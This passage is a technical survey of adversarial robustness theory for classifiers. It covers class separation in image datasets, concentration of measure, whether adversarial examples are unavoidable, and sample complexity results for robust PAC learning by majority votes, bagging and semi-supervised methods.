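|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the gaps are large enough, but only after Yang and colleagues removed a few examples from two of the datasets. They left out three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples because it contained a very noisy image and the same image twice with different labels. In Restricted ImageNet, they left out three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two noisy images.

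*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) reports the same gap for CIFAR-10 with the training and test sets combined, at 0.2118, or 54 of the 255 steps on the colour scale. An attacker could change every value by up to 26 steps without making two classes overlap, while the usual attack allows 8. The gap is this large partly because two images count as 54 steps apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much.

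### What a finite sample can show

The gap measured between classes in a sample is an upper bound on the true gap, because more examples can never increase it. No finite sample can therefore prove that the classes are separated, though a single close pair with different labels is enough to show that they are not.

The test images support a weaker, statistical conclusion. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image. If the test images are independent draws, then with 95% confidence at most about 1 in 3,300 new images would lie that close to one. This bound covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, not to every image the other classes could produce. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that close images of different classes may exist but are too rare to appear in the test sets.

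In high dimensions, a sample can look well separated even when there is no gap between the classes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, drew 10,000 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and found that the closest two were 1.25 apart. If the northern and southern halves of the sphere were the two classes, the true gap would be zero because the halves meet at the equator, but sampled points from different classes would still be at least 1.25 apart.

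Separation also doesn't show that the labels follow a learnable pattern. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest gap between classes in the training set was 0.125, twice the gap needed for robustness to the usual attack. The distance-based classifier would label all of these training images correctly and robustly, but it would do no better than chance on new ones.

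Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary networks can represent robust classifiers for these finite datasets. They trained networks with access to the test images, so the results don't measure generalization. Under attack, the networks were 99.98% accurate on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Networks that have not seen the test images are much less accurate under attack.

### When some of the data lie near the boundary

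Separation fails if even one pair of points from different classes is too close. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, instead measure how much of the distribution lies near a label change. They start from the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error for the distribution. Its labels are arbitrary where there are no data, so Chowdhury and Urner give each point there the label of the nearer class region. The margin rate Φ(r) is the probability that a random input lies within r of a point that this classifier labels differently. For example, if inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label changes at 1/2, then Φ(r) = 2r. If the data are r-separated, Φ(r) = 0.

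If Φ(r) ≤ ε, accuracy and robustness at radius r conflict very little:

- The robust error of the Bayes classifier is within ε of the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve.
- The ordinary error of any classifier with the lowest robust error is within ε of the Bayes classifier's error.
- If each input has only one possible label, the two classifiers disagree on at most ε of the inputs.

Robust error is never below ordinary error, and for the Bayes classifier it is at most ε higher, because only inputs within r of the boundary can add to it. No classifier has a lower ordinary error than the Bayes classifier, so no classifier can have a robust error below the Bayes classifier's ordinary error, which proves the first claim. The robust optimum's ordinary error is no higher than its robust error, which is no higher than the Bayes classifier's robust error, and this proves the second. If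 each input has only one possible label, the Bayes classifier makes no errors, so the robust optimum is wrong wherever the two disagree, which happens with probability at most ε.

The third claim can fail when labels are noisy. In one of Chowdhury and Urner's constructions, the data fill two separate rectangles, and in each the positive label is slightly more likely in the upper half than in the lower half. Suppose the probabilities are 51% and 49%, and each rectangle is 2 units high. The Bayes classifier follows the horizontal midline and has an error of 49%. An attacker with radius 0.02 can reach the midline from only 2% of the inputs, but this raises the classifier's robust error to 50.02%. A classifier that gives each rectangle a single label has a robust error of exactly 50%, so it is the robust optimum. The two classifiers have nearly the same error but disagree on half of the data.

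Even without noise, the agreement depends on choosing the right radius. Chowdhury and Urner consider two points with different labels, each with probability 1/2, which we can place at 0 and 1 on a line. The Bayes classifier changes its label at 1/2, so its robust error is 0 for any radius below 0.5. At a radius of 0.51, the attacker can push both points across the boundary, and the robust error rises to 1. No classifier can now do better than 1/2. A classifier that gives every input the same label achieves this, so it is a robust optimum, although it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half the probability mass. Some other robust optima at this radius still label both unperturbed points correctly, for example by moving the boundary close to one of them. Once the radius exceeds 1, every robust optimum mislabels one of the two points.

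### A radius that varies with location

A radius that suits one part of the data may be too small or too large for another. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and are 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) also have different labels but are 1.1 apart. The left pair limits any uniform radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 has zero robust error at that radius, but it passes needlessly close to the lower point on the right. A boundary that rises to about 1.45 on the right has the same robust error, even though it leaves more than five times as much room around that point.

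One proposal is an adaptive robust loss, under which a classifier should keep its label constant around each input for as far as the Bayes classifier does. A learner does not know the Bayes classifier, so it can instead draw a ball around each training example, with a radius equal to some fraction of the distance to the nearest example of another class. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels never overlap.

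For noise-free labels, Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points from these balls still approaches zero error as the sample grows, although the sample size in their bound increases exponentially with the input dimension. In small experiments with neural networks, they used two thirds of the distance instead of one half. On a synthetic dataset of sine curves, this reduced ordinary error from 10.4% to 3.8%, compared with 7.1% for the best fixed radius. Results on real data were mixed. On a Parkinson's disease dataset, ordinary error fell from 6.8% to 5.1%, but the adaptive robust loss rose from 14.2% to 16.3%. A later version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), argues that the data-generating process should determine whether a label change under a small perturbation is justified.

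### When nearly every point is close to the boundary

Some distributions allow no useful margin, because almost all the data lie near the boundary wherever it is drawn. The standard example is the uniform distribution on the unit sphere in n dimensions. If one class covers half of this sphere, all but a fraction exp(−nt²/2) of the sphere lies within a distance t of that class, measured along the surface. This is an example of concentration of measure.

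Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all sets covering half the sphere, a hemisphere has the smallest fraction of the sphere within distance t of it. It is therefore enough to prove the claim for a hemisphere.

The points more than t away from a hemisphere form a cap around the opposite pole. The cap's share of the sphere equals the share of the solid ball filled by the cone from the centre to the cap. For t up to π/4, this cone fits inside a ball of radius cos t. Volume in n dimensions scales with the n-th power of the radius, so the cap's share is at most (cos t)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nt²/2) because cos t ≤ exp(−t²/2).

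For n = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the bound is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The true share is smaller, about 0.08%. If each class covers half the sphere, the bound applies to both, so at least 98.6% of all points lie within 0.1 of the other class, even though two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.57 apart. In three dimensions, with two hemispheres as the classes, only 10% of points lie that close to the other class.

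A linear margin is therefore a much stronger assumption in high dimensions than it appears. For data on this sphere, a margin of 0.1 around a hyperplane through the centre rules out a band that contains about 99.8% of the surface, so all the data must lie in the two small caps that remain.

### The case that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Several papers in 2018 and 2019 used such arguments to ask whether any classifier can be robust. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow data that are not uniform. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere, and let V be the highest density of that class relative to the uniform density. A random point of the class is then either misclassified or within t of a different prediction, with probability at least

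1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)t²/2).

For n = 1,000, t = 0.1 and V = 1, the bound is 99.6%. But if V is above about 236, the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, using a different isoperimetric inequality because the sphere proof does not apply there. For a class spread evenly over the cube, the same conclusion holds for all but 0.7% of points at a Euclidean distance of 1, in any dimension. This distance is small compared with the cube's diameter, which is √n, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. The result does not carry over to the ℓ∞ attacks in the table above. For example, if the boundary cuts the cube in half at right angles to one axis, an attacker who can change each value by 0.031 can reach it from only about 6% of points.

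Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, consider a generative model that turns random Gaussian vectors into images. Any classifier changes its prediction within a short distance of most of the images it generates if the model is smooth, the vectors have many coordinates, and no class has more than half the probability. They point out that if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a model of this kind.

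*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a more general result, starting from a classifier's errors instead of its boundary. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the uniform sphere in 1,000 dimensions. Then at least half of the sphere lies within 0.1 of an error. Otherwise, the points farther than 0.1 from every error would cover more than half of the sphere, and all but at most 0.7% of the sphere would lie within 0.1 of those points. This is impossible, because the errors cover 1% of the sphere and none of them lies that close to those points. Applying the same bound to the half near an error shows that at least 99.3% of the sphere lies within 0.2 of an error.

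Even when the classes are separated widely enough for a robust classifier to exist, a learner that reaches 99% accuracy need not find one that is close to robust. Gilmer and colleagues place one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A perfect classifier can resist any perturbation smaller than 0.15, half the gap between the spheres. But in 500 dimensions, if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10.

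### Natural data need not be spread out

The results for the uniform sphere and the smooth generative model are consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that the classes are separated. In both cases the data form one connected region, so two classes that divide it must touch. Whether natural data have this structure is an open question. Shafahi and colleagues themselves call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data and the attacker.

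They also show that more pixels do not by themselves make the problem harder. If every pixel of an MNIST image becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the number of dimensions grows by a factor of b², but the new images occupy a tiny part of the larger space. The Euclidean perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the length of the image vectors.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that such concentration in a small volume is necessary for robustness. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and a classifier resists perturbations of size ε on nearly all the data. Then nearly all of at least one class must lie inside the region that the classifier assigns to it, more than ε from the region's boundary. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness ε from a region inside the ball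 leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this fraction is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own set and seldom within 2ε of another class's set. This condition is a version of r-separation that allows exceptions. Concentrating each class in a small volume is not enough by itself, since two classes could occupy the same small region.

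They give an example on the sphere itself. One class has distances from a pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. In high dimension the first class is extremely dense near the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. A plane that cuts off the cap containing the first class classifies everything correctly. An attacker who can move points by up to 0.01 can cause a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second to be misclassified, so the robust error is about 5% if the classes are equally likely.

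Measurements suggest that image benchmarks are closer to this example than to the uniform sphere. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate from samples the limit that concentration places on robustness, and found that trained networks usually fall far short of it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimate. For CIFAR-10 and the usual attack, concentration permits a robust accuracy above 93.7%. These estimates ignore how the labels are arranged, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels.

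The most recent test varies the resolution of the same images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) enclosed each class of three image collections in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. The box volumes had the form exp(−λn), with λ rising with resolution. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ grew from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Volumes this small make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. The estimates are rough because the collections had too few images and most of the 30,000 or more per class were altered copies.

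Trained networks nevertheless became easier to attack as resolution increased. For one network on the seed images, the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to succeed 90% of the time fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure the separation between classes, so it is unclear whether training failed to find a robust classifier for these images or none exists.

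## If some hypothesis keeps its distance from the data, can a robust one be learned?

The robust classifier that Yang and colleagues construct for well-separated classes depends on where every possible input lies, so a learner with a finite sample needs a narrower set of candidates, given by a hypothesis class. Robust realizability assumes that some hypothesis in that class labels the data correctly and gives every point in the perturbation set U(x) the same label as x. For linear classifiers and an attacker who moves inputs by up to r, this amounts to a linear margin greater than r. For other classes the condition need not involve a distance. For example, U(x) could contain every rotation of an image, and some hypothesis in the class would then have to label all of them correctly.

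Under this condition, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, but the learner may have to output a predictor from outside the class.

### One flipped bit

Without a margin, learning can fail even against an attacker who can flip only one of n input bits. Gourdeau and colleagues judge a prediction by the true label of the perturbed input. They found that only trivial classes are robustly learnable against this attacker for all distributions. A trivial class contains at most two functions, which differ on every input, so one example identifies the target. For any other class, a number of examples polynomial in n is not enough for every distribution, even with unlimited computing time.

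The proof generalizes the example of two targets that copy different bits. Any non-trivial class contains two functions, c₁ and c₂, that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, at some step we move from an input z on which the functions agree to an input on which they disagree.

Suppose each bit that affects c₁ or c₂ independently takes its value in z with probability 1 − η, for some tiny η, and the other bits are random. With high probability, every training example then matches z on all the relevant bits, so the learner can't tell from the sample whether the target is c₁ or c₂. The test point almost certainly matches z on those bits too. The attacker flips the one bit that makes the functions disagree, and any hypothesis is then wrong about one of them. With 100 bits, a million examples and η = 10⁻¹⁰, the learner's expected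 error is at least 49% if the target is chosen by a coin toss.

A margin assumption rules out this situation. Since c₁ and c₂ agree at z and disagree one flip away, at least one of them changes its label at a distance of one flip from almost all the data. That function could not be the target if the target had to keep a margin of more than one flip.

Gourdeau and colleagues also show that a restriction on the distribution can replace the margin. Suppose flipping one bit of an n-bit input changes its probability by at most a constant factor. Then polynomially many examples are enough to learn decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test one bit, against an attacker who flips on the order of log n bits. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, even classifiers that only check whether certain bits are all 1 cannot be learned from polynomially many examples under the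 uniform distribution.

The results below measure error against the label of the original input.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

The natural way to use robust realizability is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the hypothesis in the class with the least robust error on the training sample. Ordinary empirical risk minimization relies on uniform convergence, which can fail for robust error. Two hypotheses that agree on every unperturbed input may be vulnerable to perturbations of quite different inputs, so the sets of inputs on which hypotheses make robust mistakes can vary far more than the hypotheses themselves.

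*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) turns this into an impossibility result. The construction starts with 3,000 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, such as small balls around points that are far apart. For each subset of 1,000 inputs, the class contains one hypothesis that is vulnerable at exactly those inputs. It labels everything positive except one point in the perturbation set of each input in the subset. No two hypotheses label the same point negative, and all of them label the 3,000 original inputs positive.

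The VC dimension of this class is only 1. Shattering two points would require one hypothesis that labels both negative and another that labels only the first negative, and these two hypotheses would share a negative point.

Let the data be uniform over 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs, chosen at random, with every label positive. The hypothesis that is vulnerable only at the 1,000 unused inputs has zero robust error, so the data are robustly realizable. A proper learner given 1,000 examples sees at most 1,000 distinct inputs. It must output a hypothesis with 1,000 vulnerable inputs, and its best choice is to pick them all from the inputs it has not seen. At least half of those unseen inputs belong to the data, so on average at least 500 of the 2,000 inputs in the data are vulnerable, and the expected robust error is at least 25%.

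A larger sample would solve this problem. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine such classes, one for each sample size, into a class that still has VC dimension 1. No proper learner can robustly learn the combined class from any number of examples.

For the class built on 3,000 inputs, an improper learner can simply take a majority vote of any three different hypotheses. No two hypotheses share a negative point, so the vote labels everything positive and has zero robust error, even though each of the three may be vulnerable at hundreds of inputs in the data.

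The construction needs very large perturbation sets, because each input's set must contain a separate negative point for every hypothesis that is vulnerable at that input. Even with only 30 inputs, 10 of them vulnerable for each hypothesis, each set has about ten million points. If no perturbation set has more than k points, the construction shows only that a proper learner may need a number of examples proportional to log k.

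### When a proper learner is enough

Ashtiani and colleagues show that RERM does work if the margin regions of all the hypotheses, taken as a class, also have finite VC dimension. The margin region of a hypothesis is the set of inputs x for which the hypothesis assigns both labels somewhere in U(x). A hypothesis makes a robust mistake on x exactly when it mislabels x or x lies in its margin region. Let D be the sum of d and the VC dimension of the margin regions. The sets of robust mistakes then have VC dimension at most of order D log D. On a sample of order (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε², every hypothesis's robust error is therefore close to its true robust error, so RERM is a successful proper learner even in the agnostic setting.

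The class built on 3,000 inputs falls far short of this condition. Its hypotheses have VC dimension 1, but every set of 1,000 original inputs is the vulnerable set of some hypothesis, so their margin regions shatter 1,000 points. For linear classifiers and perturbation sets that are balls in any of the usual norms, the margin region is a slab around the hyperplane, and such slabs have finite VC dimension. Ashtiani and colleagues believe that most natural classes and perturbation sets meet the condition. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning fails for any neural network architecture of practical interest.

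Whether x lies in a margin region does not depend on its label, so a learner can use unlabelled examples to estimate the region's probability. Under robust realizability, the learner can discard every hypothesis that mislabels a labelled example or has an unlabelled example in its margin region, and then output any hypothesis that remains. This needs on the order of d/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors. The number of unlabelled examples scales in the same way, with the VC dimension of the margin regions in place of d. A learner that knew the exact probability of every margin region could be proper even when that dimension is infinite.

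This method depends on robust realizability. Without it, a learner could know the exact error of every hypothesis and the probability of every margin region and still not know which hypothesis is the most robust. Suppose two hypotheses each have an error of 1/3 and a margin region of probability 1/3. If the first makes all its mistakes inside its margin region, its robust error is 1/3. If the second makes only half of its mistakes inside its margin region, its robust error is 1/2. Ashtiani and colleagues give two distributions on seven points that have the same error and margin probabilities, but a different hypothesis is more robust on each.

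### Majority votes

When the margin regions are too complicated for a proper learner, an improper learner, which can output a hypothesis outside the class, can still succeed. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension d is robustly learnable by an improper learner, for any perturbation sets. Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the training sample whose size is proportional to d. It then combines the hypotheses by boosting, which adds them one at a time, giving more weight to inputs that the earlier ones got wrong. The final majority vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

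To show that this vote also does well on new data, Montasser and colleagues use sample compression. If k of the m training examples are enough to reconstruct a predictor, and the predictor makes no robust mistake on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust error is at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

On the order of d examples determine each hypothesis in the vote, so k depends on how many hypotheses the vote needs. A vote of randomly selected hypotheses must approximate the full vote at every perturbation at once, which requires a number of hypotheses proportional to the dual VC dimension, d*.

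The dual VC dimension, d*, is the largest number of hypotheses for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. For linear classifiers d* is about as large as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. The compression argument gives a sample size of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, d·d* can reach 20,470, compared with a factor of 10 in ordinary learning. The learner also has to run RERM on the order of m^d times for m examples, or 10³⁰ times when d = 10 and m = 1,000.

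Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removes the factor d* from the sample size with a much simpler learner based on bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner draws random samples with replacement from the training data, runs RERM on each, and outputs the majority vote. The number of samples is of order d* + log(1/δ). Each is drawn from only the first t training examples, where t is random and at least a quarter of m. Under robust realizability, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust error is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

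Voting helps because the attacker has to find a single perturbation of x that causes half of the hypotheses to misclassify it at once, rather than just one of them.

Montasser fixes one perturbation φ(x) for each input x. If we judge hypotheses only by their labels at φ(x), they form an ordinary class with VC dimension at most d. Each RERM hypothesis is correct at φ(x) for every example in its own training sample, because it is correct on the example's whole perturbation set. Ordinary learning theory therefore limits how often such hypotheses are wrong at φ(x). The limit holds for any φ that does not depend on the particular sample, so we can let φ(x) be the perturbation misclassified by the largest share of the hypotheses RERM would produce from random samples. For most inputs, then, only a small share of these hypotheses misclassify even this perturbation.

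The new bound also improves on an earlier one for small perturbation sets. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that when each set has at most k points, a single run of RERM needs on the order of d log(k)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. The vote removes the log k factor but requires more runs of RERM.

### A leave-one-out proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same sample size under robust realizability, with a shorter proof that also leads to the optimal agnostic bound. Their learner, binomial bagging, forms a random subset of the training data by keeping each example with probability 1/2. Its exact version runs RERM on all 2^m subsets and takes the majority vote.

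The proof counts mistakes in a leave-one-out test. Take any robustly realizable sample of m examples. For each example, train the vote on the other m − 1 and check whether it is correct on the left-out example's whole perturbation set. Let q be the number of examples that fail this check. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

For each failed example (xᵢ, yᵢ), let zᵢ be a perturbation in U(xᵢ) that the vote mislabels, and let h_A be the hypothesis that RERM produces from a subset A of the full sample. If A contains example i, h_A labels zᵢ correctly, because robust realizability lets RERM fit every perturbation of every example in A. The vote that failed on example i used exactly the subsets without i, so at least half of those subsets produce a hypothesis that mislabels zᵢ. Since they make up half of all 2^m subsets, at least a quarter of all subsets lead to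 a mistake at zᵢ.

1. **Many subsets lead to many mistakes.** Since at least a quarter of the subsets lead to a mistake at each of the q points zᵢ, the average number of mistakes per subset is at least q/4. No subset can lead to more than q. If p is the share of subsets with at least q/5 mistakes, the average is at most pq + (1 − p)q/5. This can reach q/4 only if p is at least 1/16.

2. **Many of these subsets make the same mistakes.** Each h_A is right at some of the points zᵢ and wrong at others. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, when q is at least d. (Here e ≈ 2.718.) Some single pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from at least a share 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.

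3. **Few subsets can produce that pattern.** A hypothesis trained with example i is never wrong at zᵢ. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore leave out all the examples where the pattern has a mistake, of which there are at least q/5. Only a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets leaves out q/5 particular examples.

The share in step 2 cannot exceed the share in step 3, so

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

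The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, and the same calculation for general d gives q ≤ 60d.

The count does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets. Each failed example contributes only one point zᵢ, so the proof needs only the VC dimension of the original class, not that of the margin regions.

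If the examples are independent draws from a distribution, the one left out is equivalent to a new test point. The expected robust error after m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. For d = 10, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%.

### High probability and imperfect data

Even if the error averages 1%, the vote could still do badly on an occasional sample. To guard against this, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate vote on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1. They show that the average robust error of these votes is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. The final predictor takes the majority of these votes. Whenever it is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the separate votes are wrong there too, so its robust error is at most twice their average. Learning to robust error ε therefore takes on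 the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

In the agnostic setting, no hypothesis in the class need have zero robust error. RERM may then fail on examples in its own training subset, and a fixed threshold of one half is too crude for the vote. The learner instead averages the voting shares across the different values of t and chooses the threshold on separate examples. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, the predictor's robust error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

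R* + C(√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m)

for some constant C. For example, let (d + log(1/δ))/m be 0.001. Ignoring the constant, the excess over R* is 0.001 when R* = 0 and about 0.011 when R* = 0.1. In the worst case, an excess of at most ε takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Montasser's agnostic bound, which uses a general reduction to the realizable case, has an additional factor of log² m in the term with d.

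No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor for every choice of perturbation sets. If each U(x) contains only x, robust learning is ordinary learning, so the known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply.

The bounds hold for the worst-case distribution in a fixed class, so robust learning can still need more data than ordinary learning for some particular distributions, as Hanneke and Shaeiri note. They also note that adversarially trained networks often do much better on training data than on new data. Adversarial training only approximates RERM. They leave open whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would generalize better.

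### How many runs of RERM?

An exact vote over 2^m subsets is infeasible, but a vote over a random selection of them is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method uses on the order of d* + log(m/δ) runs of RERM for each value of t, while Montasser's learner uses on the order of d* + log(1/δ) in total. Both methods can do all their runs in parallel, whereas boosting must run sequentially. If RERM is efficient for a class and d* is at most polynomial in d, as it is for linear classifiers, then robust learning under robust realizability is also efficient.

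For some classes d* is exponential in d, and Montasser proves that a learner sometimes needs that many runs of RERM. For every d and every sample size, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 that shows this. If a learner runs RERM fewer than d* times, then for some class in the family and some robustly realizable distribution, its robust error is above 20% with probability at least 1/3. With d = 10, even 2,046 runs may be too few. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three hypotheses that fit separate parts of the data achieves an optimal error rate.

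In these hard classes, each hypothesis has a number, and each input has a sign and a list of at most B = 2^d − 1 numbers. Hypotheses whose numbers are on an input's list label it with the opposite of its sign, and all others label it with its sign. The class is so large that many hypotheses still fit all the examples, and the target is unlikely to be among those RERM has returned.

If the learner has received 2B hypotheses, they can be split into two halves of size B. One positive input has the first half as its list, and one negative input has the second half. Hypotheses in the first half label both inputs negative, and those in the second half label both positive, so none of them distinguishes the two inputs. The target is on neither list, so it labels the first input positive and the second negative. Montasser shuffles the names of the inputs at random so that nothing else reveals which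 is which, and the learner can only guess their labels. With one more hypothesis, the total would be 2B + 1 = d*, and two lists of length B could no longer include them all.

This lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through RERM. A learner that uses other information about the class might need fewer runs.

Binomial bagging can also produce a proper learner for some classes. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of its hypotheses, the class contains a hypothesis that agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share 1/k of the collection dissents. If this number is finite, replacing the vote with such a hypothesis gives a proper robust learner with a sample of order (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε, whatever the perturbation sets. In the class built on 3,000 inputs, the majority of all the hypotheses is positive everywhere,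 with at most one dissenter at any point. But every hypothesis is negative somewhere, so the projection number is at least the number of hypotheses.

### Fewer labels

The VC dimension gives the right sample size for the worst perturbation sets, but some perturbation sets make learning much easier. As an extreme case, suppose the class contains all functions on an infinite input space, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the attacker can replace any input with any other. Only a constant classifier can be robust against this attacker, so under robust realizability, one example is enough to determine which constant is correct.

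Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, show that unlabelled examples allow this kind of reduction in the number of labels a learner needs. They make each hypothesis undefined at every input in its margin region, which turns the class into a partial concept class. An undefined prediction counts as a mistake because the attacker can force a mistake there whatever the true label is. The VC dimension of the partial class, VC_U, is the largest number of inputs that the original class can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant across each input's perturbation set. It is never larger than d when each perturbation set includes the input itself, and it can be zero when d is infinite.

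The learner works in two stages:

- From the labelled examples, it learns the partial class with ordinary error at most ε/3. This takes on the order of VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level. The resulting predictor h₁ is accurate but not necessarily robust.
- It uses h₁ to label the unlabelled examples and runs an agnostic robust learner on them. The output is the final predictor h₂.

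The mistakes of h₁ add little to the final error. Some hypothesis in the class has zero robust error on the true labels. Since h₁ mislabels at most an ε/3 fraction of the inputs, that hypothesis has a robust error of at most ε/3 on the labels that h₁ assigns. The agnostic learner comes within ε/3 of that, so h₂ has a robust error of at most 2ε/3 on those labels. Switching back to the true labels adds at most another ε/3, so the robust error of h₂ is at most ε.

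The number of unlabelled examples depends on which robust learner the second stage uses. With the 2019 learner, Attias and colleagues needed on the order of d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Using the agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri instead reduces this to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the best robust error on the assigned labels is at most ε/3.

Unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed by an arbitrarily large amount. For any n, there is a class with VC_U = 0 for which a learner without unlabelled data needs on the order of n labelled examples. If the learner also has on the order of n unlabelled examples, the number of labels it needs does not depend on n. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable gap. For linear classifiers through the origin and an attacker who moves inputs by up to γ, VC_U is about 1/γ² in high dimensions, so the number of labels needed does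 not grow with the dimension.

Attias and colleagues show that proper learning can still fail with any finite number of unlabelled examples, by the same argument as for labelled ones. Proper learning becomes possible if the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur, because it can then discard every hypothesis that has any of those inputs in its margin region and use the labels to choose among the rest.

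The saving also depends heavily on robust realizability. If the best hypothesis in the class has robust error η, the two-stage learner guarantees only 3η + ε. To guarantee η + ε, a learner may need as many labels as it would without unlabelled data, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. For some classes, a number of labels proportional to VC_U cannot guarantee an error much below 1.5η. The best achievable factor between 1.5 and 3 is unknown.

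## What does a margin wider than the attacker's reach add?

If a linear classifier's margin only just covers the attacker's radius r, a perfectly robust classifier exists, but the number of examples needed to learn it can grow with the number of input coordinates. A margin wider than r removes this dependence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved both results for attacks measured in any ℓp norm with p > 1, including ℓ∞. Let n be the number of coordinates and m the number of examples.

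- If the margin is exactly r, there are distributions on which the expected robust error is at least of order n/m, while a support vector machine's ordinary error is at most of order 1/m.
- If the margin is r + γ, an algorithm achieves an expected robust error of order (D/γ)²/m, where D is the diameter of the data after the attacker has perturbed them. The number of coordinates does not appear.

In this section γ is the excess margin, the part that remains after the attacker has used up r.

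### A margin with nothing to spare

The lower bound comes from data on n parallel line segments. For Euclidean attacks, each segment is 4.5r long and has a gap of about 2r near its middle. Points before the gap are negative and points after it are positive. The hyperplane through the centres of the n gaps is the only linear classifier that is robust at radius r on all the data.

An accurate classifier only has to pass through each gap, which leaves it almost r of room on either side, but a robust one has to pass through the exact centre. Otherwise, some data lie within r of the boundary. The learner can locate each centre only from the examples nearest the ends of the gap, and it has to do this separately for each of the n segments.

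With 1,000 coordinates and 100,000 examples, each segment has about 100 examples spread over a length of 2.5r, so they are about 0.025r apart. If the learner's boundary crosses each gap midway between the nearest examples on either side, it typically misses the gap's centre by about 0.0125r. The ordinary error is zero, since the boundary is still nearly r from all the data. But about 1% of the data are slightly less than r from the boundary, so the robust error is about 1%, which is n/m. Reducing the robust error to 0.1% would take about a million examples.

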